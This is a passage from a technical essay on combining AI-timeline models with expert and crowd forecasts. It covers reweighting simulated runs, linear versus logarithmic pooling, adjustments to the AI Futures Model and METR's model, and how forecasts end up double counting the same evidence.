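In the example, the sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is 400 × 0.625² + 600 × 1.25² = 1,093.75, so the effective sample size is about 914. Sampling errors are roughly 5% larger than with 1,000 equal weights.

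The measure ranges from 1, when a single run carries all the weight, to $N$. It is only a guide, because its formula treats the quantity of interest as unrelated to the weights, as the derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows. That is seldom true when a modeller has chosen the weights to change a related quantity. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) warns that the measure can differ substantially from the exact value.

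### From 53% to 3.75%

The XPT superforecasters are a much harder case. Hadshar reported that Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070 with their inputs, but that they gave 3.75% when asked directly. To match the 3.75%, the modeller gives each run that reaches TAI by 2070 a weight of 0.0375/0.53 = 0.07 and every other run a weight of 0.9625/0.47 = 2.05. A run that reaches TAI by 2070 then counts about 1/29 as much as one that does not.

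Even so, the effective sample size is about 51% of the original. It stays this high because 47% of the runs already ended in the outcome the superforecasters considered likely, and those runs still have equal weights. The opposite change, from 3.75% to 53%, would shift the odds by the same factor but leave only 13%. Effective sample size shows whether there are enough runs for a precise calculation. In the 51% case, simulating twice as many futures would restore the lost precision, but it would not reconcile the model with the forecasters.

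Relative entropy measures the disagreement better, and here it is 0.59. For comparison, an earlier working paper on tilting by Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002) matched a model to interest rates implied by the futures market, which gave an average relative entropy of 0.13. Making the model follow a standard rule for how central banks set interest rates gave 0.35, and imposing a textbook theory of consumption and asset returns gave 0.66. The economists interpreted the 0.66 as a sign that the model's forecasts had to change radically to satisfy the theory. They warn that a poor fit doesn't show whether the model or the theory is wrong, though in that example the theory made the forecasts worse.

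If the Direct Approach is right about everything except what it leaves out, moving to 3.75% requires evidence 29 times as likely in a world without TAI by 2070 as in a world with it. Superforecasters might believe they have such evidence in the long record of technologies that took decades to change the economy. But a modeller who accepts evidence that strong has little reason to trust the model's other forecasts, since the model gave more than half its probability to futures that the evidence almost rules out. The reweighted dates also look strange:

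| TAI arrives | Direct Approach with superforecasters' inputs | After reweighting | Superforecasters' direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2050 | 38% | 2.7% | – |
| by 2070 | 53% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| by 2100 | 66% | 30% | 3% |

In the reweighted set, TAI has less than a 4% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 27% chance of arriving in the following 30 years. Nobody on the panel forecast this jump. It appears because the modeller matched a single date, so a run in which TAI arrives in 2071 counts 29 times as much as one in which it arrives in 2070. Matching several dates, or the forecasters' whole distribution, would smooth out the jump.

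However, the superforecasters' answers for 2070 and 2100 are incoherent, so no weights can match both. The modeller would have to ask the forecasters for coherent answers before reweighting. If they settled on 5% by 2100, the effective sample size would fall to 38% of the runs, with nearly all the weight on the third of runs in which TAI does not arrive this century.

### What a forecaster would have to believe

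Reweighting can also show how a model's inputs would have to change for its output to match an outside forecast. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas developed the method for insurers in *Reverse sensitivity testing* (2019). It starts with a change in the model's result that would worry a risk manager, such as a rise in the size of extreme losses, and finds the weights that produce this change with the least relative entropy. The next step is to compare each input's distribution before and after reweighting. The inputs whose distributions change most are the most likely to be responsible for such a loss. The method needs only one set of simulations, which helps when a model is slow to run.

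A simplified compute-based model can illustrate this reweighting. In the model, TAI arrives by 2070 if growth in effective compute exceeds a requirement. Growth and the requirement are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2 OOMs, and their means give a 53% chance of TAI. Reweighting to the superforecasters' 3.75% lowers average growth by 0.7 OOMs and raises the average requirement by 1.3 OOMs. The changes are proportional to the variances, so the requirement, which the modeller was less sure about, changes more.

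But these lower growth rates would contradict the superforecasters' own forecasts of spending and algorithms. The modeller can prevent this by adding a second target that keeps average growth where the forecasters put it. The requirement then has to rise by about 1.7 OOMs, or nearly 50-fold. The modeller can ask the panel whether a requirement that high is plausible. Forecasters who say yes disagree with the model about one number. Those who say no must think that something other than compute will slow AI progress, a view that no choice of the model's inputs can express.

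An input can shift even if it has no effect on the result. If high spending usually comes with fast algorithmic progress in the simulations, giving less weight to futures with fast progress will also lower average spending. Pesenti and colleagues offer a version of their measure that controls for this dependence between inputs.

### Futures the model does not contain

Reweighting can't create a future that the model never simulates. If no run contains a blockade of Taiwan, the probability of a blockade stays at zero under any weights. If the simulated time horizons for the end of 2028 range from 50 to 2,000 hours, no weights will give an average of 3,000. The minimisation then has no solution, so the modeller at least learns that the model and the forecast are incompatible.

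A target near the edge of the simulated range is more dangerous, because the calculation still gives an answer. In the 2002 paper, the model's forecasts for September 1993 were close to those of the futures market, and half the runs kept about 40% of the weight. A year later, interest rates were rising faster than the model had predicted. Matching the market at that point left half the runs with less than 10% of the weight, and the reweighted forecast stopped abruptly where the simulated runs ended. Robertson and colleagues recommend checking both the effective sample size and how much weight the heaviest runs carry.

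Several targets can conflict even if each is possible alone. A modeller can adjust the weights to meet one target, then another, and repeat the cycle. Diaconis and Zabell explain that if any weights satisfy all the targets, this process converges on those with the least relative entropy, and if none do, the weights never converge.

### Near and distant targets

If the modeller reweights the simulated futures to match a forecast of when TAI will arrive, the model adds nothing to the forecast of that date. After reweighting to 3.75%, the chance of TAI by 2070 is the superforecasters' answer, and the model contributes only to other quantities, such as spending in those futures. If the modeller instead matches a forecast of a nearer quantity, such as next year's time horizon, the forecast of the TAI date still comes from the model and shifts according to how the two quantities are related in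 the simulated runs.

For normally distributed quantities, Krueger and colleagues give the size of this spillover. Let the near quantity have a standard deviation of $\sigma_1$, the distant one $\sigma_2$, and their correlation be $\rho$. If the outside forecast moves the near mean by $d$, the distant mean moves by

$$\rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,d$$

Suppose a panel expects the time horizon at the end of 2027 to be one doubling shorter than the model does. The model's standard deviation is one doubling for that horizon and four years for the arrival date of some later milestone. If the correlation between the two is −0.6, reweighting to match the panel makes the milestone's expected arrival 2.4 years later, compared with just under ten months later if the correlation is −0.2.

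These correlations often come from a modeller's simplifications. If each run has a constant growth rate, a panel's forecast of one fewer doubling next year removes five doublings over five years, a 32-fold reduction. If growth in each year is independent of the last, the same forecast removes only one doubling. A model with random jumps in algorithmic progress falls somewhere in between. Before using a near-term forecast to shift a distant date, the modeller should therefore check that the runs include temporary setbacks as well as permanent ones.

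The main advantage of matching a near-term forecast is that it can be checked soon. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Suppose 90% of a model's runs reach that mark by then. Matching the experts would give half the total weight to the 10% of runs that don't, and would reduce the effective sample size to 36% of the number of runs. If an AI reached the mark in 2027, the modeller would know that this emphasis on slow runs had been a mistake. The panel's median year for AGI was 2050, conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and no result as early as 2027 could settle whether that was a good forecast.

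A modeller can also match short-run and long-run forecasts at once. Tallman and Zaman (2018) do this for the economy in *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts*, using estimates for the current quarter and surveys of long-run expectations. They attribute their gains in accuracy to correcting the model for structural breaks. A model of AI progress fitted to past trends could need the same kind of correction if the trend has changed, but the modeller would need a long-run forecast worth matching.

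### Halstead's reweighting of the AI Futures Model

Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, applied the method to AI in the group's Q2 2026 update. He forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Halstead's parameters, the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident, partly because of unknown problems that would mostly cause delay, and reduced them to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted all the runs to match his distribution and used them to estimate when AI would equal the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

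This was a mild change. If Halstead had matched only the two dates, runs with an Automated Coder before 2030 would have a weight of about 0.86, those between 2030 and 2035 a weight of 1, and later ones a weight of 2. The effective sample would be about 90% of the original. Reweighting also has an advantage over moving every later milestone back by the same number of months, because it accounts for whether the model's late runs tend to go from automated coding to expert-level AI faster or slower.

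The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which could shorten the path between the two milestones, and reweighting can't add it. Halstead therefore also edited the runs themselves. He drew a maximum interval between the milestones at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and moved the later milestone to an earlier date wherever a run exceeded that maximum. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum interval, to allow for steps in real research that the model omits and that can't happen in parallel.

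The late runs may still be late for the wrong reasons. One of Halstead's concerns was that progress in alignment (how reliably AI does what its developers intend) might lag behind technical skill and so delay automated coding. The same problem could also slow the research that comes next. In the model, however, an Automated Coder arrives late for reasons such as a high compute requirement, and the later progress in those runs reflects those causes. Giving these runs more weight corrects the date of automated coding but may still leave the later milestone too early. The six-month minimum helps only with the shortest intervals. A better forecast would need runs in which slow progress in alignment delays both stages.

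## Averaging a model with judgment, or adjusting its result

Halstead adjusted the AI Futures Model's result by judgment when he lowered it from 70% to 60%. Pooling combines forecasts using a formula with stated weights, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A pooled probability always lies between the forecasts that go into it, but an adjusted one can fall outside that range. If a model gives 40% and a crowd gives 30%, a forecaster who learns of an export ban that neither forecast accounted for can go down to 20%.

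### Linear and logarithmic pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If the model gives $p$, the crowd gives $q$ and the model's weight is $w$, the pooled probability is

$$P = wp + (1-w)q$$

A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1-w}$$

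Suppose a model gives a milestone a 70% chance by 2030 and a crowd gives it 10%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 40%. The odds are 2.33 and 0.11, and their geometric mean is 0.51, so the logarithmic pool gives 34%. The two formulas differ much more when one forecast is extreme. Pooling 50% with one in a million gives 25% by the linear formula and 0.1% by the logarithmic one.

The linear pool is the right choice when the forecasts come from rival sets of assumptions, only one of which is true. Each weight is then the probability that a set of assumptions is true, and the formula is the law of total probability. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that compute drives progress as the model assumes, and would accept the model's 70% if it does and the crowd's 10% if it doesn't, the combined forecast should be 40%.

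The logarithmic pool suits forecasts from people who have each considered everything they know, partly because it gives the same result whether the forecasters update on news before pooling or someone updates the pool itself. Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if the milestone is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. The odds in each forecast double, so the model's 70% becomes 82% and the crowd's 10% becomes 18%. The logarithmic pool then gives 50% either way, while the linear pool gives 50% if the forecasts are updated first and 57% if the pool itself is updated. If the weights are probabilities of rival assumptions, 57% is correct, because the news was more probable under the model's forecast than under the crowd's, so the model's weight should rise to 61%. Someone who uses a linear pool therefore has to revise the weights as evidence comes in.

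Neither formula adds up separate evidence. If two forecasters start at 50%, see independent evidence and each arrive at 70%, both formulas give 70%. A person who had seen all the evidence would say 84%. A model and a crowd usually share some evidence, so the best answer in such a case is between 70% and 84%.

A modeller should convert forecasts to the same condition before averaging them. Suppose a modeller and a crowd agree that a milestone has a 70% chance without a government slowdown and 20% with one, and that a slowdown has a 40% chance. The modeller reports 70%, assuming no slowdown, and the crowd reports its unconditional forecast of 50%. The average is 60%, which would be right only if a slowdown had a 20% chance, but both put it at 40%. Averaging the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume the fastest feasible development, with a crowd's unconditional dates would cause the same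 problem.

### Epoch AI's weights

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight the ten published forecasts it reviewed. They weighted models by how likely the assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and judgmental forecasts by how likely the forecasters were to be well calibrated on this question.

| Forecast | Transformative or general AI by 2050 | Average weight in its group |
|---|---|---|
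| **Models** | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (from the length of AI research so far) | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions (from past jumps in economic growth) | 8% | 0.16 |
| Insights still needed | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 |
| **Judgments** | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of practised forecasters | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus crowd | 63% | 0.23 |
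| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 40% | 0.08 |

Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models, because each starts from different assumptions, and a logarithmic pool for the judgments, because each forecaster had presumably considered everything. These choices match the reasoning above, although the five models' assumptions do not exclude one another and some of the forecasts define the milestone differently. Epoch AI never averaged the models with the judgments. It treated the models as a starting point and the judgments as views people reach after considering such models.

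For 2050, the result depends more on the staff's weights than on the formula, although Epoch AI warned that its results depend on both, and more on the formula. Applied to the models' probabilities in the table, the linear formula gives 29% and the logarithmic one 24%. (Epoch AI's published figure, from curves fitted to each forecast, was 27%.) But one staff member gave the biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave them 0.14, and with their individual weights the linear formula gives about 41% and 16%. For the judgments, which were closer together, both formulas give 57%.

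### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates research at a leading AI company. Human engineers and AI systems write code, which researchers use to run experiments on limited compute. The experiments improve the company's algorithms, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, and AI systems with more effective compute can do more of the coding. The model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which matters most once AI has taken over the coding.

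To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model requires an estimate of the effective compute at which AI could replace the company's entire coding staff, which nobody can measure in advance. In the version that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, a forecaster extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon and guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and forecasters guess the rest.

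The required horizon is a particularly uncertain guess. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years at four months per doubling.

The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo's preferred setting makes each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at every length of task should eventually have an unlimited horizon. This setting gave a forecast of 2029 for the Automated Coder, and changing only this setting to a constant doubling time moved the forecast to 2034.

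AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how a forecaster's impressions can change a model's inputs. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so most of the change had other causes, mainly faster measured growth in time horizons. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030 without a similar cut.

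### Three ways of setting the requirement

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and the leading developer's revenue. The model runs separately with each of the three measures, and each forecaster chooses weights for combining the results in a linear pool. The coding speed-up gets the most weight.

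A simplified version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. If AI makes engineers $u_0$ times as fast today, an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of $u_{AC}$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The doubling applies to the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, so on these estimates the Automated Coder arrives in 21 months, in May 2028.

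Each estimate mixes data with judgment. Kokotajlo's twofold estimate of today's speed-up is a compromise between three sources. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey had a geometric mean of fourfold, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7-fold for AI research labour as a whole. The 20-fold requirement was reduced from the 32-fold that the full model implies, because the model ignores the possibility that AI completes coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

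For the doubling time, Kokotajlo started from Anthropic's employee surveys, in which the speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. This implies that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Adjusting for an unusually strong model in the later survey lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and he then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The two surveys are hard to compare because, according to the AI Futures Project, the earlier figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

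Changing one estimate at a time shows which of these judgments matter:

| Changed estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Fourfold speed-up today | September 2027 |
| 1.2-fold speed-up today | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 32-fold speed-up required | September 2028 |

Changing the requirement has little effect on the forecast, which is an advantage over the time horizon. Raising the requirement from tenfold to 40-fold adds only about 11 months. But today's speed-up is hard to measure, and the forecast varies by 20 months across its plausible values.

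The revenue method relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold a year, then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. If that were 100 times today's revenue, the leading developer would reach it in 24 months at tenfold annual growth, or in 31 months at sixfold. The method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers.

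The time-horizon method has a further problem if benchmark tasks are much easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. At those ratios, Kokotajlo's one-year requirement (2,000 working hours) corresponds to about 50 to 60 hours of real work. An AI that completed such tasks 80% of the time would be very useful, but a company probably wouldn't prefer it to its whole engineering staff. Raising the requirement could correct for this, and a 33-fold increase would add five doublings, or about 20 months.

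### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* criticises the larger model for depending too heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kwa leaves out time horizon and research taste. If $L$ is human labour, $C$ compute, $A$ algorithmic efficiency and $f$ the share of research tasks that AI can do, his equations are

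$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}, \qquad \frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{AC}{H}\right)^{v}$$

Here $H$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ controls how quickly the share rises after that. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the effect of human labour, and automating 95% multiplies it by 20. In Kwa's model AI never automates every task, while in the AI Futures Model it eventually does.

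This model also gives a reason for the simplified speed-up method. The speed-up is $u = 1/(1-f)$, so $u - 1 = f/(1-f)$, which by Kwa's second equation is a power of effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the excess speed-up doubles at regular intervals. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. His range for $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2, which gives doubling times of 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. Going from a twofold to a 20-fold speed-up takes 21 months at the fast end and 58 months at the slow end. This comparison is rough because Kwa's speed-up covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but it suggests that much of the difference between their dates comes from one judged number.

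Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, based partly on other models and on asking around. A smaller model makes it easier to see which guesses matter, but its results still depend on them. He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is hardly anything to test it on. The model also can't forecast what happens after AI surpasses the best researchers, which the AI Futures Model is meant to do by modeling research taste.

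### Adjusting the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish the model's results with their own parameters and then their all-things-considered forecasts. Their medians have moved as follows:

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 (earlier model) | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
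| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | December 2027 | November 2027 |

A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. In December 2025 Lifland chose a later date than the model's mainly because he thought it probably had limitations and mistakes he didn't know about. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress, whereas the model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

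Lifland adjusted the later stages in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and he raised it to 60%. The model omits automated hardware research and chip production, which he thought could have a substantial effect within a year or so.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model instead. He moved the model's date back by a year out of caution and widened the distribution in both directions. In August 2026 he moved the date forward by a month, because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario.

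Data shortages and hardware research are good reasons to adjust the model's forecast, because others can check whether the model omits them and argue about the size of their effect. The possibility of unknown mistakes is a weaker reason to adjust in a particular direction, since mistakes can make a model too slow as well as too fast. Lifland pointed out that his instinct to lengthen the earlier model's forecast had served him well, and that model did turn out to overstate how much AI would speed up research, but this is only one case. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, during 2027. If they are right, his December 2025 adjustment made the forecast worse.

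Writing an adjustment as a pool can make it easier to examine. Halstead lowered the model's 70% by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%. A linear pool gives the same results with 80% weight on the model and 20% on an alternative that has a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Halstead didn't describe his reasoning this way, but doing so would let a critic ask what would have to go wrong for the alternative to be true, and whether 20% is a fair weight.

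### The dispute over parameters without data

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the earlier model, the one behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time even if it starts at a nanosecond. The forecasters included no uncertainty about the 10%, and titotal found no data to support it. He fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

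He also objected to forecasters replacing a calculation with a guess. The model's documentation described an S-shaped curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen instead of this fit. The fit put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, whereas Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

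Lifland agreed that more empirical validation would be good but said it wasn't feasible for every factor that mattered. He defended intuitive adjustments to parameters and argued that the model was the least bad one available. Publishing it let others find its faults, and the project paid titotal $500 for finding some. Lifland later accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts, and that he had probably tuned those parameters to some extent to fit his existing beliefs.

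Lifland is right that leaving out a factor for lack of data is also a judgment. Leaving a term for AI-assisted research out of a model amounts to assuming that such assistance has no effect. He was also entitled to overrule the RE-Bench fit, because early data on an S-shaped curve are weak evidence of where it will level off, and the fit itself used an assumed ceiling. The documentation should have made clearer that the simulation used his judgment rather than the fit.

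However, titotal's objection to the 10% holds up well, because the result depends so heavily on it. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and has to reach ten years of work, which was Lifland's requirement, and ignore any speed-up from AI research:

| Reduction in each doubling time | Time to reach a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months |
| 5% | 51 months |
| 10% | 37 months |
| 15% | 28 months |

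A forecaster who chooses between these rows without data is largely choosing the arrival date. Lifland later added a range for the reduction, which at least shows this uncertainty in the result.

Time horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend, but this does not settle the dispute, because a single change to a faster constant rate would look much the same so far. In December 2025 Kokotajlo himself leaned against reading the speed-up as evidence for the accelerating curve, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and developers had been expanding reinforcement learning at a pace they could not sustain.

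### When three methods agree

In August 2026 the time-horizon, speed-up and revenue methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, became slightly more confident. How much confidence the agreement deserves depends on whether the methods could have gone wrong separately. If $n$ estimates have errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average's error is

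$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

When three methods each have errors with a standard deviation of two years, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1.2 years if the errors are independent and 1.9 years if the correlation between each pair is 0.8. In the second case, averaging all three is barely more accurate than using one.

The correlation is probably high, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods. Someone who expects an Automated Coder soon may unintentionally choose a fast doubling time, a low requirement and high revenue growth. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen results from the simplified speed-up model before setting his parameters for that method.

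The forecasts also varied more between forecasters than between methods. The all-things-considered medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The forecasters' adjustments account for some of this spread of more than two years, but it still suggests that the date depends more on who chooses the parameters than on which method they use.

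All three methods also depend on the same account of how AI speeds up research, so they could agree even if that account is wrong. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three versions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

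Agreement between different kinds of forecast calls for similar caution, because the forecasts aren't fully independent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. The consistency does strengthen it somewhat, since these methods involve many people and don't share one set of equations. But surveyed experts and market traders read about the same new AI systems that modellers use to update their trends, and some of them read the models too.

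The AI Futures Project could make the agreement among its three dates more informative by having a different person set the parameters for each method. Each person would record their parameters before seeing any results or the others' choices. If the dates still agreed, one person's expectations could no longer explain the agreement, though a mistake in the shared model still could.

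## Double counting and how to detect it

Double counting occurs when the same evidence or cause moves a combined forecast more than once. This happens easily because forecasters who adjust a model seldom know everything its data already reflect, and modellers seldom know what a crowd of forecasters has already taken into account. Double counting can make AI progress look too fast or too slow. It can also leave the forecast date about right but overstate its certainty.

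### Events already in the trend

Suppose algorithmic efficiency has grown by 0.5 OOMs a year, and past breakthroughs supplied 0.2 of that. A forecaster who expects more breakthroughs adds another 0.2 and gets 0.7. Over five years, this predicts 3.5 OOMs of growth instead of 2.5. A milestone that needs 2.5 OOMs then appears 3.6 years away instead of five. Sales planners make the same mistake when they add a promotion's effect to a forecast whose data already include past promotions.

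A rate of 0.7 would be correct for someone who expects breakthroughs to contribute twice as much as before, with 0.3 from the smooth part and 0.4 from breakthroughs. The adjustment should include only the change in what breakthroughs contribute. To calculate that change, the forecaster has to know how much of the past trend came from breakthroughs, and estimates vary widely. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of a gain of 0.32 OOMs a year, which leaves a smooth rate of only about 0.04.

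A forecast can also count setbacks twice. Halstead worried that poor alignment might delay automated coding, but noted that alignment problems had already reduced the measured speed-up from AI, so the trend should reflect them. These problems would justify a further delay only if alignment improved more slowly than technical skill and came to limit progress as a whole.

### One risk discounted twice

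Suppose a crowd gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2030, after allowing for a 20% chance of a government pause that would rule it out. The crowd's forecast without a pause is then 30%/0.8 = 37.5%. A modeller who doesn't know that the crowd already allowed for a pause multiplies the 30% by 0.8 and gets 24%.

A modeller who disagrees with the crowd about the pause has to remove the crowd's estimate before applying a new one. If the modeller thinks a pause has a 40% chance, the right answer is 0.6 × 37.5% = 22.5%, while discounting the published 30% would give 18%. If $s$ is the crowd's probability of a pause and $a$ its forecast of the milestone with one, the general formula for the forecast without a pause is

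$$P(A \mid \text{no pause}) = \frac{P(A) - s\,a}{1 - s}$$

If $a$ is 10% instead of zero, the result in the example is 35%. The modeller therefore needs three numbers from the crowd, but crowds usually publish only one.

An adjustment for vague risks is harder to remove from a forecast than an adjustment for a pause. Lifland moved his forecasts later to allow for unknown mistakes in the AI Futures Model. A reader who moves Lifland's published date even later as a precaution may be repeating that adjustment, and no formula can separate the two adjustments.

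### A feedback in both the data and the model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected a double-counting error in its model. The model estimates from data how much effective compute is needed to raise a measure such as time horizon. To simplify the calculation, the forecasters had assumed that effective compute was growing at the rate human researchers would have achieved without AI. But AI was already speeding up research, and the measured growth in time horizons included its contribution. The model then included AI's help in its projections, so the present speed-up was counted in both the calibration and the projection.

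Suppose horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, but would grow by only 1.0 without AI's help. The correct ratio is 2.5 doublings per OOM, but the simplified calibration gives 3. If an Automated Coder is ten doublings away, reaching it takes 4 OOMs, but the simplified calibration gives 3.3. At 1.2 OOMs a year, the wait is 40 months with the correct ratio and 33 with the wrong one.

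The approximation did little harm while AI barely affected research. The same approximation would remove 41% of the wait if AI made effective compute grow 1.7 times as fast, which is the factor Lifland and colleagues estimated for overall progress in November. A modeller can catch the error by checking the first year of the projection against the data. In the example, the projection starts at 3.6 doublings a year, but the data behind it show three.

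A related dispute concerned the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, which allowed for both AI's help with research and the accelerating curve that titotal criticised. One reason the forecasters gave for expecting such a curve was METR's finding that the doubling time was 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with seven months for 2019–2025. A critic objected that faster research could explain the same data, so using the data to support the curve as well was double counting. Lifland answered that faster research and the accelerating curve were separate mechanisms.

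A single observed speed-up can't fully support both the curve and the claim that AI's help is accelerating progress. The doubling rate had risen twofold. If AI's help made progress 10% faster, the curve and everything else had to explain the remaining rise of about 1.8-fold. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for the curve and relies more on conceptual arguments, such as the one about unlimited horizons. This avoids using the data twice but leaves little data to support the curve.

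The choice can move the predicted date by years. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor did, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes a significant part of the change to smaller modeled research speed-ups before that point.

### Sources that share evidence

Forecasts can also overlap because the forecasters have seen the same evidence. In the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would achieve by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to the 196 days that METR estimated for the 50% horizon since 2019. Many experts probably started from METR's trend, though they may have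 reached their figure in other ways. If so many did start from it, averaging their forecast with a model that extrapolates the same trend would add little information.

Forecasters also borrow from one another. For example, Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for AI's coding speed-up partly reflected Lifland's opinion. If Lifland's view makes up a third of Kokotajlo's estimate, a simple average of their estimates gives Lifland's view two thirds of the weight.

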